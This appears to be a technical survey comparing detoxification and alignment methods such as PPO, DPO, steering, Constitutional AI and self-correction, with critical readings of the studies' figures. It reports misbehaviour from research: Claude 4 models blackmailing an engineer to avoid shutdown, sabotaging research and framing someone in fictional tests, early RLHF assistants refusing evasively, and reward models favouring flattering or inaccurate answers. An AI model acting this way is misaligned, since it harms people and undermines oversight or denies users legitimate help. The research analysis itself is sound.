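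On toxicity alone, PPO did about as well as the two inference-time methods, and DPO did better than all three. The inference-time methods had similarity scores of 0.3 or less, which Klein and Nabi treat as a sign of degenerate text. CHRT's output was also repetitive, with a ratio of different words to text length of 0.10, compared with 0.32 for the untreated model. High similarity isn't always good, though, because a model can get it by copying the prompt.

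DPO and SimPO, both forms of preference training, differ by 21 points. DPO differs by less than that from either inference-time method, so the result of comparing training with steering depends heavily on which algorithms are chosen.

Klein and Nabi do not report perplexity for any of the rival methods. In a side experiment, they trained the model only to avoid the toxic paraphrases, with no harmless ones to imitate. Toxicity fell to 0.0% because the model began writing strings of a single character.

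### Why the rankings disagree

The four comparisons differ in almost everything that could affect the outcome.

| Study | Model | Test prompts | What the trained models learned from | Lowest toxicity (trained or steered) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faal and colleagues | GPT-2 Small | toxic and non-toxic web text | toxicity classifier | PPO | perplexity, trained models only |
| Deng and Raffel | GPT-2 Large | non-toxic web text | Perspective scores | RAD | perplexity, similar for both |
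| Coalson and colleagues | Pythia and Llama, up to about 1 billion parameters | toxic and non-toxic web text | pairs written by GPT-2 | RAD (apart from their own method) | perplexity, DPO only |
| Klein and Nabi | Mistral-7B | prejudiced statements | hate-speech classifier for PPO, unspecified pairs for DPO | DPO (apart from their own method) | similarity to prompt only |

The preference pairs probably explain much of DPO's poor performance against RAD. Lee and colleagues' pairs are continuations of Wikipedia sentences. Coalson and colleagues also tested their models on BOLD, a set of openings taken from Wikipedia, where DPO reduced expected maximum toxicity by a factor of 1.8 to 2.9. On AttaQ, the set of provocative questions, the factor was only 1.3 to 1.7. Coalson and colleagues attribute the better result on BOLD to the pairs and the openings both coming from Wikipedia. DPO might therefore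 have done better on web text if its pairs had been made from web text too.

DPO may have had the opposite advantage on Mistral-7B. Klein and Nabi trained their own method on harmless statements from the collection that supplied the test prompts, and on machine-written toxic paraphrases. They do not say whether they trained DPO on the same material, but if they did, its training pairs closely matched the test.

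The studies also applied the methods at different strengths. Faal and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty during training to target a divergence of 18 from the original model over texts of only 20 tokens. By the usual formula, best-of-n sampling would need about 180 million samples per prompt to reach that divergence. Coalson and colleagues kept DPO at settings chosen for another model, and perplexity hardly changed, which suggests that their training altered the model much less.

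Changing the steering strength alone can reverse a ranking. When Ko and colleagues ran RAD on GPT-2 Large at several settings, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.271 at α = 10, 0.211 at α = 50 and 0.114 at α = 500. The published figures are 0.218 for PPO and 0.196 for Quark, so RAD scores worse than both at the weakest setting and better than both at the strongest, if one ignores the changes in Perspective. A fairer test would run every method at several strengths and compare toxicity at equal perplexity or equal KL divergence. None of the four studies does this for both steering and training.

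Klein and Nabi sampled at a temperature of 0.1, and Faal and colleagues at 1.0. A low temperature can weaken steering, as it seems to have done with SASA, but it can increase the effect of training. Suppose that at temperature 1.0 a toxic token is twice as likely as a clean one before training, and the clean token is 1.5 times as likely as the toxic one afterwards. Training then reduces the toxic token's share of their combined probability from 67% to 40% at temperature 1.0, and from 99.9% to 1.7% at 0.1.

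How well a method handles a type of prompt may depend on whether its model was trained on that type. Faal and colleagues trained their PPO model to continue both toxic and non-toxic prompts, and it reduced expected maximum toxicity by 73% on toxic prompts and 67% on non-toxic ones. RAD's reward model was trained only on online comments, and RAD did much worse on toxic prompts. The results come from different models and classifiers, so this explanation is tentative.

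### "RLHF" without human preferences

Several of these experiments use RLHF algorithms without human preference data. Klein and Nabi describe PPO as their RLHF baseline, but its reward was the output of a hate-speech classifier. Scalena, Sarti and colleagues (2023), in *Let the Models Respond*, also used a hate-speech classifier to reward two chat models, though they call this learning from model feedback. Faal and colleagues left a reward based on human preferences to future work. In Coalson and colleagues' DPO experiment, the preferred text in each pair was the one GPT-2 wrote without toxic steering.

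Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people labelled individually as toxic or not. A person choosing the better of two answers can also reward relevance, accuracy and a sensible refusal, which a toxicity score doesn't measure.

Scalena and colleagues prompted their detoxified version of Falcon-7B with a racist remark about Black people's looks. The reply called the remark a "remarkable piece of prose", described its author as a fan of someone named Stan Dickens, and added that an ugly nose doesn't matter much. Perspective scored the reply 0.32, well below the usual threshold for toxicity, but few people would prefer it to a plain objection.

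When PPO and RAD both optimize a toxicity score, comparing them can't show whether training on human preferences produces a less harmful assistant than steering does.

### Steering models that are already aligned

Developers can combine the two approaches by steering a trained model. Ko and colleagues applied SASA to the assistant version of Llama 3.1-8B, using the challenging prompts. Without SASA, the model had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.727 and a toxicity rate of 0.892. SASA lowered these to 0.283 and 0.208 at α = 100, and to 0.234 and 0.171 at α = 500.

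SASA evidently removed a lot of toxicity that the assistant's training had left, at least when the model had to complete half-sentences chosen for being provocative, a task users seldom give an assistant. Ko and colleagues report no perplexity for this test, so the effect on fluency is unknown.

They also point out that SASA cut expected maximum toxicity by 68% on the assistant but only 51% on the base model Llama 2-7B, and infer that an aligned model's activations separate toxic from harmless text more clearly. That may be right, but the two models also belong to different generations of Llama. A test on the base version of Llama 3.1-8B would have isolated the effect of alignment.

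In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) steered models they had first trained with DPO. DSCD needs no helper model. It computes next-token predictions at several layers and combines three of them to estimate what a toxic continuation would contain. It then favours tokens that score much higher in the last layer's prediction than in this estimate.

The test prompts were adversarial requests from the SafeEdit dataset, so the results concern compliance with harmful requests more than rude wording. The table gives the average share of answers that each judge rated safe, for the version of DSCD that locates the toxic layer separately for each prompt.

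| Model | Judge | Untreated | DSCD | DPO | DPO and DSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B, uncensored chat version | RoBERTa classifier | 36.0% | 50.9% | 56.4% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, assistant version | RoBERTa classifier | 42.1% | 57.9% | 50.8% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, assistant version | GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.6% | 48.8% | 55.6% |

Adding DSCD to DPO raised the share of safe answers by 3 to 7 points. Fluency, which Dong and colleagues measured by the variety of word sequences, dropped slightly, from 6.99 to 6.90 on Llama and from 7.68 to 7.45 on Qwen.

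These gains are small enough to be partly due to chance. The DPO scores behind the averages are nearly all whole percentages, which suggests that each of the five test categories had no more than about 100 prompts. The GPT-4o results cannot confirm the gain on Llama, because the figures for the combined method are identical to those from the RoBERTa classifier. This looks like a copying error, since two different judges would probably not give exactly the same scores.

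When each method is used alone on Qwen, which one does better depends on the judge. DSCD leads by 7 points under the RoBERTa classifier, and DPO leads by the same margin under GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues consider the classifier less accurate because it relies on particular words rather than the meaning of the answer. If so, DPO was the stronger method on Qwen. On Llama, DPO led under the classifier, while DSCD led slightly under GPT-4o, at 62.4% against 60.0%.

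Adding DSCD to ordinary supervised fine-tuning produced larger gains. On Qwen, the share of safe answers rose from 56.4% to 72.8% when rated by the classifier and from 62.4% to 70.8% when rated by GPT-4o. Steering the standard chat version of Llama 2-7B, which Dong and colleagues had not trained further, raised the share by 8 percentage points on the classifier's ratings but only 3 on GPT-4o's.

Coalson and colleagues provide further evidence, though from base models, that combining the approaches reduces toxicity more than either does alone. Their method, IF-GUIDE, estimates which tokens in the training data most increase the likelihood of toxic text, and training then lowers the probability of those tokens. Over all prompts, expected maximum toxicity on the four models was 0.101 to 0.135 with IF-GUIDE alone, 0.118 to 0.162 with RAD alone, and 0.031 to 0.042 with both.

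Adding DPO to IF-GUIDE helped much less, and on Llama 3.2-1B it did not help (0.133 with DPO, 0.127 without). IF-GUIDE also reduced fluency, raising perplexity on web text by 4% in the smallest model and 29% in Llama. Coalson and colleagues did not test RAD on their DPO-trained models, so their results don't show whether strong steering can make up for weak preference training.

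## Human ratings of assistants trained on preferences and on a constitution

Many assistants learn from people's choices between two answers, unlike the models in the direct comparisons, which were trained with classifiers. Developers also use people's choices to judge the finished assistant.

### From choices to Elo scores

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with Anthropic's language models. At each turn, the worker chose one of two answers and continued the conversation from there. In helpfulness chats, workers chose the more helpful and honest answer. In red-teaming chats, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful answer.

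These choices trained the reward model. To evaluate finished assistants, the researchers let two of them answer side by side and counted how often workers preferred each one. They converted the counts into Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. If one model's score is Δ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

If workers prefer assistant A to assistant B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and A leads by 400 · log₁₀ 3, or about 191 Elo points. With a lead of 100 points, A would win 64% of comparisons. (Bai and colleagues print the formula for this win rate without the minus sign, which gives the weaker model's share.) Elo scoring is the Bradley–Terry model in different units, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

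Only differences between Elo scores are meaningful, so scores from separate studies are not comparable. A model with a high score may still be unsafe, because it may have beaten only worse models.

Some studies use a model as the judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports both human and model judgments comparing Beaver-v3 with Alpaca-7B. Beaver-v3 is an assistant trained in three rounds with separate scores for helpfulness and harm.

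| Beaver-v3's lead over Alpaca-7B | Human judges | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 238 points (80% wins) | 268 points (82% wins) |
| Helpfulness | 364 points (89% wins) | 245 points (80% wins) |

*Safe RLHF* describes the human and GPT-4 judgments as almost consistent. That is fair for harmlessness, but the gain in helpfulness was much larger in the human judgments than in GPT-4's.

### The first RLHF assistants and their evasive answers

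Human raters preferred the answers of OpenAI's InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, but its effect on toxicity was much smaller. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labelers and the Perspective API both rated continuations of 1,729 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. When the prompt included an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without the instruction, it did no better than GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic text, its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

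This fits what the labelers had rewarded. They prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The least toxic model in the test was trained only on answers written by labelers, without reinforcement learning. Raters also liked its continuations least, possibly because they were very short or degenerate.

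Anthropic trained for harmlessness directly. Its first dataset contained about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Crowdworkers found an assistant trained on both kinds much less harmful than one trained on helpfulness alone, and still very helpful. But the two goals conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other, where it tended to score the answers workers had rejected higher than the ones they had chosen.

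Early versions of the assistant also gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues blame the way they collected the data. Replying only "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score high on harmlessness, and it is easier for a model to learn than being helpful. Red-teaming workers always chose the more harmful answer, so their conversations got steadily worse. As a result, the data contained few replies that handled bad requests well, for example by explaining the harm or trying to change the person's mind. Adding more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning only partly solved the problem.

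### Constitutional AI step by step

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that explains its refusals, without using any human labels for harmlessness. The example below shows how the method would handle an invented request from a user who wants to secretly read a flatmate's text messages.

1. **Helpful model.** The process starts with an assistant trained by RLHF for helpfulness only. It tells the user how to get past the phone's lock screen.
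2. **Critique.** The program picks one of 16 principles at random, for example one about advice that encourages illegal activity, and asks the assistant to criticise its own answer. The assistant writes that the answer helps the user to invade someone's privacy and may be illegal.
3. **Revision.** The program asks for a rewrite without the harmful content. The assistant now advises against reading the messages and suggests talking to the flatmate. Critique and revision run four times, each time with a newly drawn principle.
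4. **Supervised training.** The program discards the original answer and the critiques. A pretrained model learns to give the revised answers directly. To keep it helpful, the training data also include the helpful assistant's answers to ordinary requests.
5. **AI comparison.** The newly trained model answers the request twice. Answer A is a one-line refusal, while answer B explains the problem and offers advice. Another model, the feedback model, sees both answers and a principle from a second set of 16, such as one that asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be likelier to give. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to A and 0.8 to B.
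6. **Reward model.** These probabilities become training targets for a reward model. It fits this pair best if B's reward is higher than A's by log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.
7. **Reinforcement learning.** The model from step 4 trains against the reward model, as in ordinary RLHF. Answers like B become more probable.

In one variant, the feedback model reasons step by step before it chooses. Its probabilities then tend to be near 0 or 1, and training on them made the assistant's answers extreme. Bai and colleagues therefore limited the probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6. A probability of 0.99 becomes 0.6, which reduces the target difference in reward from 4.6 to 0.4.

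The method still depended on human feedback. The reward model learned from 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and the assistant in step 1 had also learned from human choices. People also wrote the principles, the example critiques and 42,496 of the red-team requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm. Choosing principles at random could also have odd effects. For a question about shoplifting, the fourth critique was that discussing illegality might be too intense for young children, apparently because the principle drawn was about children. The final revision no longer mentioned that theft is illegal.

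### How the constitutional assistant compared with RLHF

Crowdworkers made 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 harmlessness comparisons between 24 versions of the assistants. They judged the fully trained constitutional models more harmless than the RLHF models, including those trained on human harmlessness labels. The constitutional models were also less harmful at a given level of helpfulness. After supervised training alone (step 4), the constitutional model was less helpful than both kinds of RLHF model, and its harmlessness was between theirs. Step-by-step reasoning by the feedback model made the final assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

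Bai and colleagues describe the constitutional assistant as "virtually never evasive". When a user asked about the best career for a woman, the RLHF assistant declined to answer, while the constitutional assistant recommended a career that matched her interests and abilities. Too much training, however, made the model add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to many replies.

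The harmlessness comparison put the RLHF assistant at a disadvantage, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The assistant's human labels came from the earlier project, whose instructions had probably rewarded evasion, but workers in the new tests were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. The experiment shows that AI feedback can train a harmless assistant that engages with difficult questions. It cannot show that AI feedback is better than human feedback collected under the same instructions.

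A Google team led by Harrison Lee compared AI and human feedback more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* in 2023. Human raters judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI feedback, 76% after training on human feedback and 64% before either. The two kinds of feedback were practically equal on helpfulness in dialogue, with win rates against the starting model of 63% for AI feedback and 64% for human feedback, and on summaries, with 71% and 73%. However, the human labels for dialogue came from Anthropic's published data, so they may have had the weaknesses described above.

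### One general principle against many specific ones

Bai and colleagues had chosen their principles informally. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity", could replace those principles. They worded the idea in nine ways and trained three assistants, each with 175 billion parameters. All three started from the same partly trained helpful model and used the same prompts, so only the reward model differed.

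| Principles for the AI comparisons | Human helpfulness comparisons | Crowdworkers' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, from *Constitutional AI* | 97,706 | helpful and harmless |
| General | 97,706 | equally helpful, nearly as harmless |
| General | none | increasingly unhelpful and evasive |

The general principle therefore worked almost as well as the specific ones for ordinary harms, as long as the reward model also learned from human helpfulness choices. Halfway through training, the assistant trained without those choices was about as harmless as the first assistant. It later became evasive, and its harmlessness rating fell because the workers again had instructions to mark down evasion.

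Kundu and colleagues also used a model that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 4, how harmful a human rater would find a conversation. Its scores gave the opposite ranking, with the evasive assistant the least harmful of the three. The model was trained only on ratings of harm, with no instruction about evasion, so the ranking depended on how each measure treated unhelpful refusals.

Kundu and colleagues wrote specific principles against an assistant expressing a desire for power, self-preservation, self-replication, risk or an identity of its own. A reward model trained with these principles recognised such statements slightly better than one trained with the general principle. The largest gap was for identity, where the model trained with the general principle preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. That model also had to be very large, since its performance jumped between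 52 and 175 billion parameters.

After reinforcement learning, both assistants trained on the general principle expressed much less desire for power or survival than the one trained on the 2022 principles. The reward model trained to detect such statements scored the responses, so the result lacks human confirmation. Kundu and colleagues warn that a general principle leaves what is good for humanity to the model's interpretation, which will depend on culture, language and era.

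### A replication with Llama 3-8B

Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the method on a much smaller model, Llama 3-8B. After learning to follow instructions, the model criticised and revised its answers to harmful questions. Zhang used about 10,000 of the revised conversations as supervised training data. GPT-4o then chose one answer from each of a set of pairs, and Zhang trained the model on 5,000 of these choices with DPO instead of PPO.

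The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%, a relative reduction of 41%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation in two turns, dropped from 6.05 to 5.46, or by 10%. Most of this loss was in the second turn, where the score fell by 19%, compared with 3% in the first. (Zhang's abstract attributes the success rates to MT-Bench, but they come from HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.)

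The final model sometimes repeated a polite closing sentence over and over. Zhang calls this model collapse and traces it to revised answers that contained repeated emojis, so cleaning the training data might have prevented it. Zhang concludes that only larger models can improve themselves this way, but one experiment at one model size is little evidence for that, especially when the training data was flawed.

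No people rated the answers in this study, and GPT-4o's choices did not always favour the open explanations that the original method was meant to encourage. In one example Zhang gives, a user asks which bank robbers got away with it, and GPT-4o preferred an answer that made the excuse of needing too much research over one that discussed the seriousness of the crime. The study shows that constitutional training can make a small model refuse more harmful requests, but it has no RLHF model for comparison.

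### Raters' tastes and rare failures

Human ratings reflect the tastes of a small group. About 40 contractors labelled the data for InstructGPT, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and usually only one person judged each comparison. At an early stage of Anthropic's first RLHF project, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on only about 63% of a sample of 320 comparisons.

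Raters can also reward answers that only look good. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts, and found that workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. The reward model learned similar preferences. In one test, it scored a fluent but inaccurate explanation of US presidential elections far higher than an honest admission of ignorance. If raters prefer agreeable answers, a model can likewise learn to flatter its users.

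Rare failures are hard to find with human ratings. The InstructGPT team asked labelers to flag violent content, harmful advice and several other problems, but most of these were too rare in responses to customers' requests to show a significant difference between models. The *Constitutional AI* comparisons were better suited to finding them because workers were trying to provoke harm, but 8,135 comparisons between 24 versions amount to fewer than 700 answers per version on average. If a version gave a disastrous answer once in 10,000 tries, that many answers would have about a 7% chance of including one.

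Elo scores also don't measure how much better or worse an answer is. Suppose an assistant gives a slightly better answer than its rival in 99 of 100 comparisons, but gives detailed instructions for making a poison in the other one. It would still lead by about 800 points. Ratings are good evidence about typical answers, including whether a refusal is useful, but a developer worried about rare harmful answers needs to count them separately.

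### Principles drawn from people's reasons

The same gap affects principles that researchers derive from preference data, because people rarely mention a danger when neither of the answers in front of them is dangerous. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Preferences* that only 2.5% of the reasons labelers gave for choosing between ordinary answers mentioned safety, and 0.7% mentioned fairness. In a survey they also studied, which asked people what principles an AI should follow in general, the figures were 10.7% and 11.5%.

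An earlier method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a model infer the principles behind people's choices. Bell and colleagues instead had a model turn people's stated reasons into principles. A program grouped similar principles, and a model summarised each group. The final constitution contained five principles from the labelers' reasons and five from the general survey. The five from the labelers' reasons were selected for how well they predicted the choices.

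Of the 51 people who compared this constitution with one from the earlier method, 41 preferred it for their own use and 40 for governing AI in the United States. But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, neither set had a clear advantage, except that the earlier method's principles scored slightly higher on fairness. People therefore seem to have preferred the constitution as a whole, particularly its coverage of safety and ethics.

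Bell and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B on each constitution, using critique, revision and DPO. They gave both models 100 red-team prompts and sorted the answers by theme. The model trained on the new constitution made harmful or violent suggestions in 11% of its answers, compared with 37% for the other model. This difference is too large to be due to chance variation among the prompts, although members of the research team sorted the answers themselves, to spare crowdworkers the toxic material. The new constitution used both reasons and general values, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The general values probably produced much of the safety gain, because the labelers seldom mentioned safety in their reasons.

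### Teaching the reasons behind a constitution

Anthropic's more recent work also uses reasons, but as training material. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes took harmful actions in fictional tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all the harmlessness data Anthropic had used to train these models consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model could not use tools or act by itself. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the training had not covered situations like those in the tests, so the model fell back on what it had learned from web text, including stories about badly behaved AIs.

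Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it took a harmful action in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
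| A larger set with ethical reasoning | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Showing the right action helped only a little, and adding an explanation helped much more. Sets of examples filtered by the RLHF reward model's scores worked even less well than the plain examples in the second row, probably because the reward model was also unreliable in such situations.

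The advice set is the most informative because it differs most from the test. In these conversations, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. To make them, Claude drafted a request and an answer, then rewrote the answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. They attribute the effect to ethical reasoning. Rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning.

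Before training a base model as an assistant, they also trained it on model-written documents about the constitution and model-written stories in which AIs behave well. With a large set of these texts, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The 65% is not comparable with the 22% in the table, which averages three kinds of scenario. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

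In 2022, the constitution guided the revisions and comparisons that produced the training data, but the assistant was not trained on the document itself. In the 2026 experiments, the model also learned what the constitution contains and how to reason from it. The evidence has also changed from crowdworkers' opinions of chat answers to automated counts of harmful actions. These counts can reveal failures that ordinary chats would never provoke, but they do not measure whether people find the assistant more helpful or less evasive.

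## Tests of self-correction against written principles at inference time

A developer can also use a constitution without training the model. The prompt includes the principles, and the model is asked to check its draft against them and revise it if it violates any. The revised answer goes to the user rather than being used for training, as it is in Constitutional AI. The method works only if the model can find and fix its own violations without making good answers worse.

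### Reflect step by step

*Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which one model performs every step. In the paper's example, a user asks where to buy a gun to protect their family, and the constitution has four principles.

1. The model sees the principles and the question, and writes an answer about licensed dealers, gun shows and local laws.
2. It scores this answer from 1 to 5 on each principle. It gives a 2 for considering different cultural perspectives, a 3 for asking clarifying questions and a 4 for each of the other two.
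3. If every score were 3 or higher, the program would return the answer. Here one score is lower, so the model writes a critique and then a revision. The revision adds that some communities see guns as a matter of protection and tradition, while others want stricter rules.

Scoring first saves computation and is meant to protect good answers from needless changes. The steps can repeat, but the experiments used one round.

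Bell and colleagues took 500 prompts from each of two red-teaming datasets and wrote a constitution for each dataset. GPT-4.1 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on each principle, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as a violation. The baseline model already had the principles in its prompt, so the table shows what scoring and revision added.

| Constitution and prompts | Model | Violations, principles in prompt only | Violations, Reflect |
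|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve principles, PKU-SafeRLHF | GPT-4.1 Mini | 7.7% | 3.5% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.3% | 13.3% |
| | Mistral-7B | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Ten principles, HH-RLHF | GPT-4.1 Mini | 10.4% | 2.0% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 6.0% |
| | Mistral-7B | 13.8% | 7.7% |

These percentages are of all scores, not of answers. Under the first constitution, Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers each violated an average of 5.7 of the twelve principles before revision and 1.6 afterwards.

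The principles that Bell and colleagues tested have little to do with harm, although they present the lower rates as a gain in safety. They deliberately chose principles that the models had not been trained to follow, such as using gentle humour, including postcolonial critiques, considering the next seven generations and mentioning major events in US history. None of the 22 principles forbids insults or help with a crime, and one rules out refusing questions outright. In its first answer to one prompt, GPT-4.1 Mini already declined to explain how to cause psychological harm through trolling, and the revision added a joke about a dinner guest who juggles knives. In another example, a parent who wanted help with a child's chores got a revised answer that mentioned the Great Depression and the Underground Railroad.

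The team also tested GPT-4.1 Mini with a plain constitution that asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reflect lowered the violation rate from 0.27% to 0.20%. With 500 prompts and three principles, that would be a drop from four violations to three among 1,500 scores, which is too small to show any benefit. An adapted version of Self-Refine, an earlier critique-and-revision method, had a violation rate of 0.60% after one round and 0.53% when run to completion. On the twelve unusual principles, the adapted Self-Refine had lower rates than Reflect (1.8% and 1.4%, compared with 3.5%) but used far more tokens.

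A further test used a constitution that called for harmful answers instead of harmless ones. The tone became more combative, but the average harmlessness score fell only from 4.95 to 4.68, and the model still did not comply with the truly harmful requests. The principles in the prompt evidently did not override what the model had learned in training.

### How far to trust the judge

To check GPT-4.1's scores, Bell and colleagues had 50 people rate answers on the same principles. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on whether an answer violated a principle 81% of the time for the first constitution and 89% for the second, while people agreed with one another 80% and 85% of the time. Since GPT-4.1 agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another, scoring errors are unlikely to explain a drop as large as Claude's 34 points.

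The check is less reassuring about rare violations. The judge and the human raters disagreed in 19% and 11% of cases, both higher than any violation rate after Reflect on the same constitution. High agreement is also easy to reach when violations are rare. If human raters see a violation in 5% of cases, a judge that never reports one still agrees with them 95% of the time.

A model judge can also consistently reward the wrong thing. Bell and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 favours answers that list each principle explicitly. A revision that follows a critique of one principle is likely to mention that principle, so part of the improvement may come from naming principles rather than following them better. Model-judged tests can show that answers fit a set of written rules better under the judge's interpretation, but not that readers would find them less harmful or more useful. The human raters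 in this study were not asked that either.

### Revised answers as training data

Each use of Reflect produces a first answer and sometimes a revised one, which developers can use for training. Bell and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 Mini on such data and tested it on the twelve principles without showing it the constitution. The original model averaged 1.68 out of 5, mainly because ordinary answers don't contain postcolonial critiques. Supervised training on 1,664 revised answers raised the average to 4.60. DPO on 1,364 pairs, with the revised answer preferred, raised it only to 1.70.

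The choice of pairs probably explains much of the difference. The model wrote both answers in each pair with the principles in its prompt. On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, first answers written this way averaged 4.55 and final answers 4.65. DPO learns from the contrast within a pair, so it may have learned to add a missing joke but not the eleven other features that both answers shared. Supervised training teaches the model to reproduce the whole answer, including the features that came from the prompt.

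DPO also used a lower learning-rate multiplier (0.1, compared with 2 for supervised training) and made fewer than half as many updates. The default rates behind these multipliers may differ, but DPO had probably barely changed the model, so the experiment is poor evidence against DPO.

DPO did reduce toxicity in a study where the paired texts differed in toxicity. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) had four assistant models continue statements from ToxiGen and rewrite their own toxic continuations. They then used DPO to train each model to prefer its rewritten text. Across the four models, the share of continuations that Perspective scored as toxic fell from 34–40% to 8–22%.

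When Bell and colleagues used the supervised model inside Reflect, its answers could be worse than those of the ordinary model with Reflect. They suggest that the supervised model had learned to mention the principles without following them, so its self-evaluation missed the violations. Such answers could also have misled GPT-4.1, in which case the average of 4.60 is too high.

### When revision makes answers worse

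Research on reasoning gives reason for caution about self-correction. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) concluded that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 newer open models. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics.

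Let A be the share of first answers that are correct, R the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H the share of correct answers that it spoils. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

On the reading questions, Llama 3.1-70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed only 5.4% of its correct answers to wrong ones. But 89% of its first answers were correct, so it lost more correct answers (159) than it gained (122).

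The same arithmetic applies to harmful answers. If 0.27% of answers contain violations, a method that repaired all of them would still increase the total if it introduced violations into more than about 0.27% of the good answers. This may be why the Self-Refine variant did worse than no revision on the plain constitution, with nine violations against four, although the difference could also be due to chance.

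Choosing which answers to revise can improve accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, Zhang reports 80.8% accuracy without revision, 72.3% when every answer was revised and 86.0% when a trained classifier chose which to revise. He describes the classifier results as exploratory. They support the idea behind Reflect's threshold, but Reflect relies on the model's own scores, which tend to indicate violations that GPT-4.1 does not detect.

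Some measured changes may not be corrections. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that, in small and medium-sized models, most apparent effects of self-correction come from whether a program can extract the final answer from the text. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found the most consistent gains on tasks where answers are easy to verify, but did not test long-form writing. An insult is usually easier to spot than a faulty step in an argument, so self-correction may work better for toxicity than for reasoning.

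### Moral self-correction

*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether RLHF-trained models could avoid bias when told to. One question describes a grandson and grandfather trying to book a cab and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. Nothing in the text indicates which one, so choosing the grandfather relies on a stereotype. In a 175-billion-parameter model, an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced the bias score by about 43%. Having the model first reason about how to follow the instruction reduced it by about 84%.

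The instruction could also make the model overcorrect. Without it, the largest model was 3% less likely to recommend admitting a Black student to a law course than an otherwise identical white student. With the instruction and reasoning, it was 7% more likely to recommend the Black student.

These models received the instruction before answering and had no draft to revise, so the test resembles Reflect's first step more than its critique step. It also measured bias, not toxicity. Ganguli and colleagues found that the ability appeared at 22 billion parameters, but *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) disputes that threshold. More recent toxicity tests also found large effects in much smaller models.

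### Tests that measure toxicity

In *Explaining Intrinsic Moral Self-Correction with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2025) had six models complete 500 toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They then asked each model to make its text clear, respectful and non-toxic, and repeated the request three more times. They measured toxicity as the average score from two classifiers.

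| Model | Toxicity, first draft | After one revision | After four | Perplexity, first draft | After one revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-2.6B | 0.633 | 0.364 | 0.311 | 15.7 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.650 | 0.244 | 0.218 | 16.3 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.573 | 0.191 | 0.154 | 18.4 | 23.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.268 | 0.072 | 0.046 | 21.9 | 34.7 |
| Zephyr-7B alpha | 0.222 | 0.062 | 0.047 | 22.1 | 22.7 |
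| Zephyr-7B beta | 0.238 | 0.105 | 0.078 | 25.4 | 25.8 |

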